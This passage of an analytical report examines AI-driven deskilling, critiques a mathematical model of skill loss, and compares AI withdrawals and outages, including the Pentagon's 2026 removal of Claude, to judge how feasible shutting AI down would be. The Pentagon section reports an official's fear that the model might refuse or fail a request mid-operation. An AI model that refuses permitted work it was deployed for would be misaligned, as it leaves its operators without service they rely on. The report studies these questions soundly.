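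### Losing a skill and never acquiring it

The experienced doctors trained before AI arrived. A person who starts with AI may never acquire the skill, in which case refresher training could not restore it.

The main experiment on this question involved nearly 1,000 pupils at a Turkish high school. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, randomly divided them into three groups for mathematics practice. One had only textbooks and notes. Another had GPT Base, a chat program much like ordinary ChatGPT. The third had GPT Tutor, which used advice from teachers and gave hints instead of answers. The experiment ran for four 90-minute sessions in about fifty classrooms in autumn 2023, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*.

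In a later test without AI, pupils who had used GPT Base scored 17% lower than those who had never had it. The safeguards in GPT Tutor removed most of this harm. Bastani and colleagues conclude that pupils had used GPT Base as a crutch.

This is better evidence of cause than the Polish study, because the programs were assigned at random. It shows that pupils who can get answers from a machine may learn less of a new topic, but not that they forgot anything they already knew. Four sessions are also too few to show how such pupils would do after ten years, or how quickly they would catch up if they lost the program.

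AI can also teach. Pardos and Bhandari (2024), in *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, randomly assigned 274 people working on mathematics problems to receive hints written by ChatGPT, hints written by human tutors, or no help. Only the ChatGPT group learned significantly more than the group without help, though its lead over the human-hint group could have been due to chance. *Does Generative Artificial Intelligence Improve Students' Higher-Order Thinking?* pools 29 experiments and finds an average gain of about 0.6 standard deviations. Students who were good at managing their own learning gained about three times as much as those who were not. If students use AI on the final test, such gains are not evidence about whether people can take over from machines.

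Trainee doctors may benefit too. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that doctors who trained with AI later performed better than those who trained without it. However, the study was based on past records of only six people.

The effect on skill seems to depend on whether people still have to do the work. A pupil who gets a hint still has to solve the problem, and a doctor whose screen shows a box around a suspected polyp still has to steer the camera and decide what to remove. Machines that do the whole job are more worrying. Firms that buy AI to save labour will often want such machines, so the mild results from colonoscopy and tutoring may not apply to those firms.

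### A model of skill loss

*The enrichment paradox*, by the engineers Jeongju Park, Musu Kim and Sekyung Han, tries to predict what happens over longer periods. It describes human capability *H* on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (full competence), and delegation *D* as the share of tasks that people hand to AI. Capability changes at the rate

d*H*/d*t* = α(*H* + ε)(1 − *H*)(1 − *D*) − β*HD*.

The first part of the right-hand side represents learning, and α sets its speed. The factor (*H* + ε) makes learning faster when people already know something. The constant ε is 0.01, so people who know nothing can still learn slowly at first, for instance from books or training courses. The factor (1 − *H*) slows learning as people approach mastery, and (1 − *D*) means that they learn only from tasks they do themselves. The second part, β*HD*, represents forgetting, which is faster when people delegate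 more and when they have more to forget.

With the paper's usual values of α = 0.05 and β = 0.03, people who always delegate 20% of their tasks settle at a capability of 0.85, those who delegate 50% at 0.41, and those who delegate 70% at 0.02, even though they still do nearly a third of the work.

A second equation describes how much people choose to delegate:

d*D*/d*t* = *D*(1 − *D*)[γ(*K* − *H*) + δ*D*].

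Here *K* is the AI's capability on the same scale. People delegate more when the AI is better than they are and when everybody else is delegating. γ sets the strength of the first effect and δ the strength of the second. The two equations form a feedback loop, because people lose skill as they delegate, which makes the AI look better by comparison and leads them to delegate more.

Park, Kim and Han simulated 100 people at different values of *K*. Average capability stayed above 0.80 while *K* was below 0.80, but fell to 0.59 when *K* was 0.85 and 0.16 when *K* was 0.90. They call 0.85 the critical threshold because capability falls most steeply near it. After averaging AI models' scores on four exams and tests and dividing the averages by human scores, they conclude that GPT-4 reached this threshold in March 2023.

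This threshold depends heavily on how the simulation starts. Everyone begins with a capability of about 0.8 and delegates about 10% of tasks, and γ and δ are both 0.5. With these values, delegation rises whenever *K* + *D* is greater than *H*. If *K* is 0.9 and *D* is 0.1, the sum is 1, which is the maximum capability. Under these equations, even near-perfect experts would therefore delegate more and more until they had lost their skills, because others were delegating. With the same AI, a society that started at a capability of 0.95 and delegated only 2% of its tasks would keep its skills.

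The paper itself calls the threshold a hypothesis that follows from the model. Its definition of *K* is also shaky. A system can match people on a bar exam without being able to do a lawyer's job, and one disputed exam result can move GPT-4 from just above the threshold to just below it.

The simulations also test a rule that people must do some of their tasks without AI. The table gives the results when *K* is 0.9.

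| Share of tasks done without AI by rule | Final human capability |
|---|---|
| None | 0.16 |
| 10% | 0.22 |
| 20% | 0.31 |
| 30% | 0.42 |
| 40% | 0.53 |

The paper's main claim, that 20% practice preserves 92% more capability, is true, but people would still end up with less than a third of full competence. By the paper's own figures, such a rule would therefore not preserve "the majority of human capability", as it also claims. People would need about 40% practice to stay above 0.5, the level the paper treats as resilient. The simulation supports Bainbridge's case for hands-on time, but it suggests that a short spell in each shift might not be nearly enough.

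### Would the skill come back?

*The enrichment paradox* claims that a society that delegated to AI for a decade would need centuries of practice without it to recover, but this doesn't follow from the paper's equations. If the claim is true, shutdown would be almost impossibly hard.

Suppose people have lost the skill completely and then switch the AI off. *D* becomes 0, so the forgetting term disappears and leaves

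d*H*/d*t* = α(*H* + ε)(1 − *H*).

Starting from zero, the time they need to reach a capability *H* is

*t* = ln[(*H* + ε) / (ε(1 − *H*))] / [α(1 + ε)].

For *H* = 0.5 and ε = 0.01, this is about 4.6/α. With α = 0.05, people would regain half their capability in about 92 units of time.

The paper's supplement puts the recovery time at about 2,000 units, which is 1/(αε), or 100/α. That calculation uses the initial speed of learning throughout, and even at that speed people would get halfway in 1,000 units. In the model, learning speeds up as people learn. The first tenth of full capability takes about 50 units and the next four-tenths only 42, so people get halfway in about 92. Another part of the paper gives a recovery time of 77.8 units, which is close to the correct answer.

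Starting with less skill slows recovery less than the paper suggests. If ε, the starting level of skill, were ten times smaller, recovery would take 138 units, only 50% longer. The paper uses an ε of 0.25 for people who once had a skill, and they recover in about 28 units. A wholesaler that rehired its old buyers would therefore recover much faster than one that had to train people who had never placed an order.

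The paper does not specify its unit of time, so 92 units could be 92 weeks or 92 years. If the unit is a week, a decade of total delegation destroys the skill, but people regain half of it in less than two years. If the unit is a year, a fully competent population loses only about a quarter of its capability after a decade of total delegation, and its capability returns to 0.95 in about 37 years.

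The model does allow a nearly permanent loss of skill in two circumstances, one of which is that people keep delegating. When capability is near zero, they make real progress only if their level of delegation, *D*, is below α/(α + β), which is 62.5% with the paper's usual values. People with no skill and an excellent machine have little reason to cut back that far. A complete shutdown would force them to, so the loss the paper calls irreversible results mostly from leaving the AI on.

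The other circumstance is very slow learning. For school mathematics, the paper estimates α at only 0.013. If the unit is a year, people would need about 350 years to get from nothing to half capability. However, the same equation also describes how children learn, so it implies that a child would need about 400 years of lessons to reach the level the paper assigns to the average 15-year-old in 2003.

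Even if people could relearn the skills in two years, the delay could be ruinous, because a city cannot wait that long for somebody to learn how to run its water supply. A two-year recovery means a long *T* in the formula for shutdown cost, so deskilling can greatly raise *C* in the threshold *C*/*L* without being permanent.

### Where the model's numbers come from

Park, Kim and Han estimate β, the rate of forgetting, separately for students, doctors, pilots and people who navigate by satellite. For each group they take one decline and one length of time, and calculate the rate that would produce that decline in that time. This method fits any decline, as they more or less concede when they write that these estimates have "zero degrees of freedom". The match between the model's curves and the data is therefore no evidence that the model is right.

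Not all of the declines are cases of forgetting, either. The 17% from the Turkish experiment is the gap between pupils who learned more and pupils who learned less. The paper also says that pupils who kept practising "recovered fully", but the GPT Tutor group had largely avoided the harm. It treats a 38% failure rate among pilots as a 38% loss of capability, but the failure rate would be the same if every pilot had become 5% worse and 38% had only barely passed before.

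For the Polish doctors, the calculation leaves out learning, although they did 648 of their 1,382 examinations in the second period without AI. If the learning term were included, with α set at 1 as in the paper's estimates for these doctors, their capability would settle only about 4% below where it started, instead of the 21% drop that the calculation was meant to explain.

The paper's main test fits the equation to mathematics scores from PISA, the international programme that tests 15-year-olds every few years. The data consist of 102 points from 15 countries between 2003 and 2022. With just three parameters, the equation accounts for 94.6% of the variation. However, the paper measures delegation by the share of each country's people who are on the internet, and people can be online without delegating any mathematics. By this measure, Sweden, where 97% of people were online, had delegated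 almost all of its mathematics.

Many other things changed in those years, including curricula, migration and how long children slept. The average score across the OECD's member countries fell by 11 points between 2003 and 2018, then another 17 by 2022, so most of the decline came in the four years that included the pandemic. Each round also tests different teenagers, so a fall between rounds can't show that anyone forgot anything. According to the paper, its data cannot establish the cause.

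Even the model's count of three parameters is doubtful. The rival curves fit the scores more closely, but they rank lower in the statistical comparison because each country's starting level counts as an extra parameter. The model also needs a starting level for each country. If it takes those 15 levels from the data, they should count as parameters too, and the model would then rank below the simpler curves.

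The general idea that people lose skills they don't use is still very plausible, but these data don't show that capability collapses at a particular level of AI or that it cannot return.

### From individuals to a society

The average skill level can be a poor guide to whether a society could take over from its machines. A city, for example, needs only a few people who can run its waterworks.

Suppose that a country's food wholesalers need 1,000 human buyers within a year of switching off their AI, and that each skilled buyer can train two more every four months. If 50 skilled buyers remain, there will be 150 after four months, 450 after eight and 1,350 after a year. If only two remain, there will be 54 after a year. Average capability across the 1,000 posts starts close to zero in both cases, but only the first group can recover within the year. These figures are optimistic, because real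 buyers would also have to keep the shops supplied while they taught. They still show why a small number of specialists can matter more than how much everybody else has forgotten.

Keeping trained specialists may not be enough if people lose more general abilities. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, distinguish narrow deskilling from broad deskilling. Losing speed at mental arithmetic is narrow, and it usually does little harm because calculators are reliable. Losing the ability to reason critically would affect nearly everything a person does, including judging whether the AI is right. A government couldn't easily make up for that loss by keeping a reserve of skilled people, as it can with trained buyers. Broad deskilling is so far mostly a theoretical concern. The Turkish experiment tested only one part of a mathematics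 course, and the colonoscopy studies measured only how well doctors spot growths.

People may not need the old skill if another machine can do the job. A wholesaler might go back to an earlier program, for example. Its staff would then only have to know whether the program was ordering sensibly. This would help less if they had forgotten what a sensible order looks like.

The effects of losing a skill are also easy to overstate. Even if AI caused the whole drop in the Polish study, the doctors could still carry out colonoscopies. A clinic that switched its system off would miss more adenomas, and patients could die as a result, but it would stay open. None of these studies followed people who had handed a whole job to a machine for years, which is the situation the dependence argument is about.

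In some respects, skill tests make taking over from machines look easier than it would be. They test people one at a time, with colleagues, equipment and records still in place, whereas a shutdown might affect every hospital or wholesaler in a country on the same day. They also don't measure whether there are enough skilled people. If ten buyers with AI do the work that once took a hundred, those ten could be as skilled as their predecessors and still place only a tenth of the orders without it.

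## What happened when systems in use were withdrawn or failed

When a whole organisation loses a system, the damage depends on its people's skills, how heavily other work relied on the system, how much notice people had, and what substitutes they had. Real withdrawals and breakdowns differ widely in all these respects and in the damage they cause.

The fullest example involving AI comes from the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. In early 2026 its leaders decided to stop using a model that their staff relied on, and the United States went to war the next day.

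### The Pentagon gives up Claude

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, and Claude became the first AI model approved for classified military networks. It was still the only model on those networks in February 2026, according to Axios' *Pentagon threatens Anthropic punishment* (2026). Many analysts used it through the Maven Smart System, which is run by the data company Palantir and organises satellite images, drone footage and other intelligence. Claude helped them identify possible targets, and officials used it to prepare one-page briefs for their superiors.

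In January 2026 American forces raided Venezuela and captured its president, Nicolás Maduro. The military used Claude in the operation, and Anthropic afterwards asked Palantir whether it had done so. Anthropic called the question routine, but Palantir and the Pentagon took it as a possible threat to their access. Nothing had failed, but the question made Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, worry that the software might fail or refuse a request during the next such operation and leave American forces at risk. In podcast remarks reported by Fortune (2026), he described a "whoa moment" when the leadership realised that it might depend on one supplier "without another alternative".

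Anthropic and the Pentagon were already arguing about whether the military could use Claude for all lawful purposes, as the Pentagon wanted, or whether mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons would be off limits, as Anthropic insisted. Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026) quotes an official who threatened to cut the company off but conceded that there would have to be "an orderly replacement".

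On 27 February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products and allowed six months for a phase-out. WBHM's *President Trump bans Anthropic from use in government systems* reports that soon afterwards Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said he was declaring the company a supply chain risk, a label the government normally reserves for firms tied to foreign adversaries. He issued the formal decision on 3 March. According to the National Law Review, the Defense Department's chief information officer then ordered staff to remove all Anthropic products within 180 days and barred contractors from using them in the department's work.

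Hegseth had found that an urgent national security interest required immediate action, yet his department kept using Claude, including in the war against Iran that began on 28 February. Its leaders apparently thought that several more months of the supposed danger would do less harm than shutting Claude off immediately. This would be very good evidence of dependence if they sincerely believed in the danger, but Judge Rita Lin, who later heard one of Anthropic's lawsuits, found that they had wanted to make a public example of the company.

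Estimates of how long removal would take ranged from about three to 18 months. In February, Fortune (2026) cited a Defense One report that it could take months. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in mid-March that it would take more than a month just to start moving away from the products in use in Iran, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). Joe Saunders, who runs the security contractor RunSafe, gave the longest estimate, telling Reuters that certifying a replacement for an existing system could take 12 to 18 months. But Capital Brief reported that some defence start-ups were already replacing Claude within days. Their staff could use a new model without first getting it approved for secret networks.

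Many users did not want to change. A contractor told Reuters, in a report published by Air Force Times, that career IT staff hated the order because they had "finally gotten operators comfortable using AI". A Pentagon technologist said colleagues were "slow-rolling" the replacement because they were still building automated workflows with Claude. Developers would lose the agents they had made to search large amounts of data. Palantir would have to put another model into Maven and rebuild parts of its software, because many of Maven's prompts and workflows had been built with Claude's programming tool. Where Claude had already been removed, some staff were querying large datasets by hand in Excel.

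Michael said the department had moved about 90% of its classified AI work away from Anthropic by 10 September and would move the rest by the end of the month. Constantin (2026), in *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher*, also reports that Palantir's work on Maven had moved months earlier. On 5 October, 220 days after Trump's order and about five weeks after the deadline, the department told the BBC that it had "ceased the use of Anthropic products".

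Several people, however, told the BBC that the department had still been using Claude the week before, for research, intelligence gathering and operations against Iran, and that it was embedded in Maven. MyJoyOnline's *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*, which carries the report, also quotes Lauren Kahn, a former defence official now at Georgetown University, who thought the time it had taken showed that such systems "are not just plug and play". Michael himself made a narrower claim in November, when asked on CNBC whether the Pentagon was using Claude at all. According to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), he said that the Pentagon was not using it for war or supply chain activities, or for the things Anthropic refused to do. His answer does not rule out some office use.

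### What the seven months measure

For about seven months, nobody knew whether the removal of the embedded AI model would last, so that period is not a reliable estimate of how long a large organisation needs to remove one.

Anthropic sued in two courts because the government had relied on two statutes. Judge Lin in California issued a preliminary ruling for the company on 26 March. On 8 April, a federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the separate designation it was reviewing. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* reports that the appeals judges weighed a limited financial risk to one company against interfering with how the military obtained AI during a war.

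The final rulings were also split. On 27 August, six months after Trump's order, Lin set aside the designation in her case. The statute in that case requires a threat from an "adversary" who might sabotage or subvert a system, and she held that a company enforcing its contract in good faith was not an adversary. She called the government's evidence "slim" in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). On 25 September the Washington court upheld the other designation, two to one. That statute covers "any person" who might manipulate how a product works, and the majority held that training Claude to refuse certain tasks was manipulation, whatever the motive. Judge Henderson, dissenting, warned that the government could now blacklist any contractor that enforced lawful restrictions the government disliked.

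On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The court had not ruled on the request by 20 November, when Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before* that it would probably agree.

Because the outcome was so uncertain, it was reasonable to delay. One federal agency's chief information officer told Reuters that the agency planned to go slowly because it expected a settlement before the deadline. Some contractors considered removing Claude in a way that would let them restore it quickly. A week after Lin's August ruling, Curi (2026), in *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*, found the administration divided over Anthropic.

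The dates would be the same whether the technical work took seven months, or took four and people spent another three waiting to see who would win. The real figure could also be longer than seven months if the department left some uses in place. The war made a clean comparison even harder, since commanders had a strong reason to keep whatever was working.

The appeals court's reasoning suggests that an organisation has trouble withdrawing only the dangerous parts of a deeply embedded system if it doesn't know where it uses that system. Anthropic argued that the Pentagon could have taken a less drastic step than banning its products. The court accepted Hegseth's preference for a "clean break" because reviewing Claude's uses system by system would have been slow, expensive and uncertain.

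The Pentagon also replaced Claude with other AI. It signed contracts with OpenAI, Google and xAI, and some military departments adopted OpenAI's tools more widely during the dispute. The removal therefore tested whether the Pentagon could give up one supplier. It may have made a second removal easier, because the department now has several models to choose from. But if officials had found a danger that all these models shared, the Pentagon would have had to remove the substitutes too. In this account, only the few people who went back to Excel show what working without AI would have been like, and an official who described the change thought it was wasteful.

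A better test would be to run part of Maven without any language model for a month. Nobody seems to have tried this, and it would be undesirable to start during a war.

### A model withdrawn after three days

A much faster withdrawal that June involved the same government and company. Anthropic launched two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, on 9 June 2026. On 12 June the government ordered it to deny them to foreign nationals. Anthropic could not tell which users were foreign nationals, so within hours it switched both models off worldwide. They returned on 1 July, after 19 days.

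Anthropic controlled access to the models, so it could stop them everywhere without asking each customer to remove anything. The same order could not have stopped an open-weight model.

But this was about as easy as a withdrawal could be. The models had been available for three days, and Anthropic's older ones were still running. A firm that had moved a job to Fable 5 on Wednesday could move it back on Friday, and would know how, because it had been using the older model on Monday. In the formula for shutdown cost, *T* was very short for most users. The harm per day was also small, because they lost only the improvement of the new models over the old ones.

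The comparison with the Pentagon shows how much less users depend on a system after three days than after many months. No one had yet dismissed staff because of Fable 5, trained new recruits on it alone or had it approved for a secret network. Some customers may have been badly inconvenienced, for instance if they had promised a client work that only the new models could do. An order to switch off every language model, or to switch off Fable 5 after two years of use, would be a different kind of test.

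The June order supports an argument for pausing a model early if regulators have doubts about it. A pause in the first week may cause little disruption, whereas the same pause a year later might require a staged withdrawal. However, regulators know least about a model in its first week.

### When systems fail without notice

Outages are unplanned, so they can affect systems that no government would choose to switch off, and they give people no time to prepare.

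On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update for software that runs deep inside Windows. Microsoft estimated that about 8.5 million computers crashed, less than 1% of all Windows machines. Many of the crashed computers belonged to airlines, banks and hospitals. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days. The insurance company Parametrix estimated that the 500 largest American companies, excluding Microsoft, had direct losses of $5.4 billion. Tully and colleagues (2025), in JAMA Network Open, detected disrupted services at 759 of the 2,232 American hospitals they studied. About a fifth of the disrupted services, such as access to medical records, directly affected patients.

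CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes. But crashed computers often couldn't receive the correction, so technicians had to restart many of them by hand and delete the faulty file, which took days. The length of the outage depended much more on this manual work than on how quickly anyone found the mistake.

Amazon Web Services, which rents out computing power, had a similar failure on 20 October 2025. Two automated processes interfered with each other and left a database service in northern Virginia without a working internet address. Engineers had to repair the address record by hand, which took about two and a half hours. Other services depended on the database and could not all restart at once, so normal operation did not return for another 12 hours. The monitoring site Downdetector received more than 17 million user reports of problems at over 3,500 companies. A report takes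 little effort to file and could concern a game or a bank, so these numbers measure the reach of the failure better than the harm it did.

Both cases matter for any plan to switch a system off as a precaution and switch it on again if the alarm proves false, because restarting it may take far longer than stopping it.

On 20 October 2026, a loss of power at one Google data centre in London disrupted card payments at the bank Revolut across Europe. On 12 November, Microsoft's email and office services failed for most of a day, with users reporting trouble in 74 countries and territories, according to CityNews' *The Outage Flu of 2026* (2026). Canadian hospitals and universities lost email. A British trade union said the failure had seriously affected health care, but the British government confirmed that critical services kept operating. Hospitals rely heavily on email, but staff can usually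 speak to each other in person or by telephone instead.

The next day, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) stopped all departures in the United States after communications between its control centres failed. It was the longest nationwide ground stop in 25 years. UA.News' *Widespread Disruptions in the U.S. and the “Cyberapocalypse” on November 17* reports that the stop lasted from about 3.30 p.m. to 8.15 p.m. and that roughly 3,500 aircraft were in the air. All landed safely because some radio frequencies and radar channels still worked. The FAA counted about 12,500 cancelled flights that day, but said the stop had not directly caused all of them.

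Air traffic control had a fallback that protected lives but did not keep the service running. It could land the aircraft already flying and keep the others on the ground until the network recovered. This design is sensible, but the term "fallback" can obscure how long a service can safely stop. A system that can stop safely for five hours may be unable to stop for five weeks, since passengers and cargo would still need to travel.

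These failures also complicate the sceptics' point that people can replace infrastructure piece by piece. The Microsoft failure began with a fault in a network fix that the company started installing in the summer. The fault did little harm until November, when it coincided with rerouted traffic and a temporary shortage of servers, and more than 80% of the servers in the affected part of the network became unavailable. Microsoft said that AI had not caused the failure, but *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that AI tools are finding security flaws in widely used software, which forces institutions to repair it in a hurry. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, blamed such repairs for an outage at the National Security Agency. Engineers who must replace many pieces quickly have less time to test each one.

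### When a chatbot disappears

A few studies treat the sudden loss of a chatbot as a natural experiment, comparing people who lost access with people who kept it. At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy for about four weeks. David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky (2023) compared the work of more than 8,000 programmers in Italy and other European countries. The Italians' output fell by about half over the first two working days and then recovered.

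They may have recovered by returning to their old methods or by evading the block, which would mean they had not really lost access to the system. The second explanation has some support, because the use of tools for getting round censorship rose at the same time.

The initial drop is also uncertain. In a later analysis of more than 36,000 users, Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024) found that less experienced programmers briefly produced more and better code without ChatGPT, while experienced ones got slower at routine tasks. Perhaps beginners had been wasting time on bad suggestions. ChatGPT was four months old at the time, so nearly all these programmers had learned to program without it. A similar ban today would affect people who have never worked without it.

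Shorter interruptions also have detectable effects. Qiang Cheng, Pengkai Lin and Yue Zhao, in *Does Generative AI Facilitate Investor Trading?*, found that trading volume fell during ChatGPT outages, especially for shares in companies with fresh news. This suggests that some investors were using ChatGPT to interpret the news and waited when they could not. It isn't obvious that anyone was worse off, and investors who traded a few hours late or not at all may even have saved money.

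When OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, it removed the older GPT-4o from ChatGPT's menu without warning. GPT-5 was better by most tests, but many users disliked it. Some had built working habits around GPT-4o, and others described it as a friend or companion. Within about a day, OpenAI promised to bring GPT-4o back for paying users.

OpenAI tried again to withdraw GPT-4o in early 2026. On 29 January it announced that it would remove the model from ChatGPT on 13 February, explaining that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. Users protested again, but this time OpenAI went ahead. ChatGPT has so many users that 0.1% could be several hundred thousand people, and some of them found the loss painful.

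OpenAI had full control over the model on both occasions, and no essential service would have failed without it. The company still reversed the first shutdown because customers were upset. The second attempt was better prepared and succeeded, after nearly everyone had moved to something else. This supports staged withdrawal, although it worked partly because it left those who cared most in a small minority. People who valued a particular model's manner may also find that one with higher test scores does not replace it at all.

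### Seven years to replace a supplier

Older infrastructure gives a better idea of how long a careful withdrawal can take. In July 2020 the British government banned mobile operators from buying 5G equipment from the Chinese company Huawei from the end of that year, and gave them until the end of 2027 to remove what they already had. It feared that American sanctions would make the equipment less secure. Ministers expected the restrictions to delay 5G by two to three years in all and to cost up to £2 billion.

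The operators had argued strongly about the timetable. Philip Jansen, then head of the telecoms company BT, said it needed at least five years and ideally seven, and that a rush could leave customers without a signal. Nokia and Ericsson sold equipment that did the same job, so the operators mostly needed time. Engineers could install a new base station beside an old one, move the traffic across and go on to the next mast. Even so, the government had to postpone the deadline for clearing Huawei from the most sensitive part of the networks, from January to December 2023.

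Funding was a bigger problem in the United States. In 2020 Congress set aside $1.9 billion to help small carriers, many of them rural, replace Huawei and ZTE equipment. The carriers turned out to need about $5 billion, and Congress did not approve the rest until December 2024. A government can therefore order a feasible withdrawal and still delay it by not providing enough money.

The British timetable fits the decision model well. Spreading the work over seven years kept *C* low, but it left equipment the government distrusted in use for much of that period. Ministers accepted this because they expected the risk to grow over years.

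The replacement also left people as dependent on mobile networks as before. Britain, like the Pentagon, changed suppliers while the service continued. Sceptics say people can do this with infrastructure, and here it worked. The example is less reassuring about whether a country could do without the service itself.

### The cases side by side

| Case | How deeply embedded | Notice | Substitutes | What the loss cost |
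|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude at the Pentagon, 2026 | Deeply, including in Maven and wartime intelligence | Six months, and use lasted seven | Other AI models, after approval and rebuilding | Lost productivity and rebuilt software; no reliable total |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, 2026 | Hardly at all after three days | Hours | Anthropic's older models | Nineteen days without the improvements |
| CrowdStrike, 2024 | Deeply, in airlines, banks and hospitals | None | Manual work in some places | About $5.4 billion for 500 large US companies |
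| Amazon Web Services, 2025 | Deeply, in thousands of companies | None | Other regions or suppliers, for firms that had prepared | About 15 hours of disruption |
| US air traffic network, 2026 | Essential to departures | None | Remaining radio and radar, enough for landings | Nearly five hours without departures; many cancellations |
| ChatGPT in Italy, 2023 | Lightly, after four months | Almost none | Older methods, or ways round the block | A brief fall in coding output, though later results were mixed |
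| GPT-4o in ChatGPT, 2025 and 2026 | Lightly in most work, deeply in some users' lives | None, then 15 days | Newer models | Distress and broken habits for a minority |
| Huawei in British 5G | Deeply | About seven years | Nokia and Ericsson | Up to £2 billion and slower 5G, by official estimate |

Advance notice seems to matter most for deeply embedded systems. Britain could replace much of its 5G equipment without cutting people off, whereas a faulty CrowdStrike file closed parts of hospitals within an hour. People could manage without lightly used systems even with almost no notice. The table doesn't show how much each factor contributes, because the cases also differ in size, purpose and the quality of the measurements. The estimated cost of the CrowdStrike failure comes from an insurance company's model, while the evidence about the effects of withdrawing GPT-4o is mainly what unhappy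 users wrote.

None of the planned withdrawals led to catastrophe. Every withdrawal that OpenAI, Anthropic or a government insisted on has gone ahead or is well under way. A sceptic could fairly call this encouraging.

### The withdrawals nobody attempts

People mostly attempt withdrawals they expect to survive, so looking only at these cases makes withdrawal appear easier than it is. Suppose ten systems have shutdown costs of 10, 20, 30 and so on up to 100, and each would cause an average loss of 35 if left running. Those in charge will switch off only the three that cost less than 35 to shut down. A researcher who studies these three will find an average shutdown cost of 20, although the average for all ten is 55.

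Fable 5 could be withdrawn within hours because hardly anyone relied on it. If it had run half the country's hospitals, the government might have issued a milder order or none. Similarly, Britain chose to replace the equipment in its mobile networks, but no minister would have proposed closing the networks for seven years.

Outages partly avoid this problem, since they also affect systems that people would never dare to stop. But outages are usually short, which introduces a different bias. Engineers rush to end them, and everyone else postpones whatever can wait. A hospital may do little harm by delaying routine operations for a day, but patients will die if it delays them for a year. Multiplying one day's loss by 365 could therefore greatly underestimate the loss from a year without the system. It could also overestimate it, if people would find substitutes within a month that they don't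 look for during a one-day outage.

The absence of withdrawals can't prove that they are infeasible. Nobody has abolished the electricity supply, but hardly anybody wants to. To distinguish fear of the consequences from satisfaction with the service, a researcher would need cases where those in charge wanted to stop a system and backed down. GPT-4o's return in August 2025 is one, although a minor one, and OpenAI withdrew the model six months later. The later deadline for Huawei and the Pentagon's overrun are similar, but officials delayed those withdrawals without abandoning them.

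A deliberate test could supply some of the missing evidence. If a bank ran one branch for a week without the AI that approves its loans, it would learn more about its own dependence than it could from Fable 5's 19-day absence. The bank would have to consider busy, short-staffed weeks for the test, because if managers chose the quietest week of the year, the result would have the same selection problem.

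## Does automation let rulers do without public cooperation?

No government has yet replaced most of its workers, taxpayers and soldiers with machines, so nobody can observe how rulers treat a public they don't need. But some governments have lived on oil revenue instead of taxes, others have given up mass armies, and China's police have bought a lot of facial-recognition software. Each of these changes weakens one kind of pressure ordinary people can put on a government. If people lost freedom as a result, that strengthens Kaczynski's assumption that rulers hold back because they need people's labour. His prediction of a tiny elite also requires that only a few people control the machines.

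### Governments that live on oil

Drago and Laine expect income from AI to affect governments much as income from oil does. Political scientists have argued about oil's effect for 25 years. Most early studies were case studies from the Middle East, where almost every government had been authoritarian since independence, so researchers had little to compare. Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, widened the comparison to 113 states between 1971 and 1997. He tested whether oil exports as a share of the economy predicted a state's democracy score, from 0 to 10, five years later. He controlled for income, the state's earlier score, the Muslim share of its population and membership of the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries.

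Oil lowered the score by about 1.5 points in a state as reliant on it as Angola, Nigeria or Kuwait, where oil exports were worth about 45% of the economy. Other minerals had a slightly stronger effect. Oil also seemed to do more harm in poor countries. In Ross's model, if a country of 20 million people with an average income of $800 a year finds a field that produces $10 billion of oil annually, its score falls by 0.93 points over five years. If the average income is $8,000, the score falls by only 0.16.

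Exports of food and other crops had no such effect. Farming employs many people, and most of the money goes to private sellers, whereas wells and mines need few workers and governments take much of the income. Two explanations fit this result. Rulers may neglect people whose work doesn't fund the state, or easy money may spoil governments regardless of how many people it takes to earn it. Ross's comparison can't separate the two because oil combines easy money with a small workforce.

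Ross considered several ways oil might hinder democracy. A government with oil can keep taxes low and hand out favours, so people have less reason to demand a say. It can also spend more on its security forces. Growth from oil may also fail to bring the social changes that usually lead to democracy. All of these could apply to AI, but the link between taxes and democracy is open to doubt. Ross cites John Waterbury, who found that heavy taxes in the Middle East had provoked revolts but hardly any pressure for democracy.

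A more serious problem is that oil's effect on democracy was no longer statistically significant when Ross compared each country only with itself at other times, as he reports in a footnote to his article. This method, called fixed effects, removes lasting differences between countries, such as their colonial history, which may be why some countries with oil are undemocratic.

Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo made this objection in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011). Using fixed effects and data going back to 1800, they found no sign that oil or minerals held democracy back. Of 53 states that relied on such resources, they counted 45 that the resources had helped or left unaffected and eight that they might have harmed.

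Ross and the economist Jørgen Juel Andersen answered Haber and Menaldo in *The Big Oil Change* (2014). They reran Haber and Menaldo's models on the same data and accepted their result for the years up to the 1970s. But for most of that time hardly any country had much oil income. No country produced $100 worth of oil per person before 1918, and only four did in 1949. A few large Western companies also kept most of the profit from oil in poorer countries until the 1970s, when governments nationalised the industry or forced better terms on the companies.

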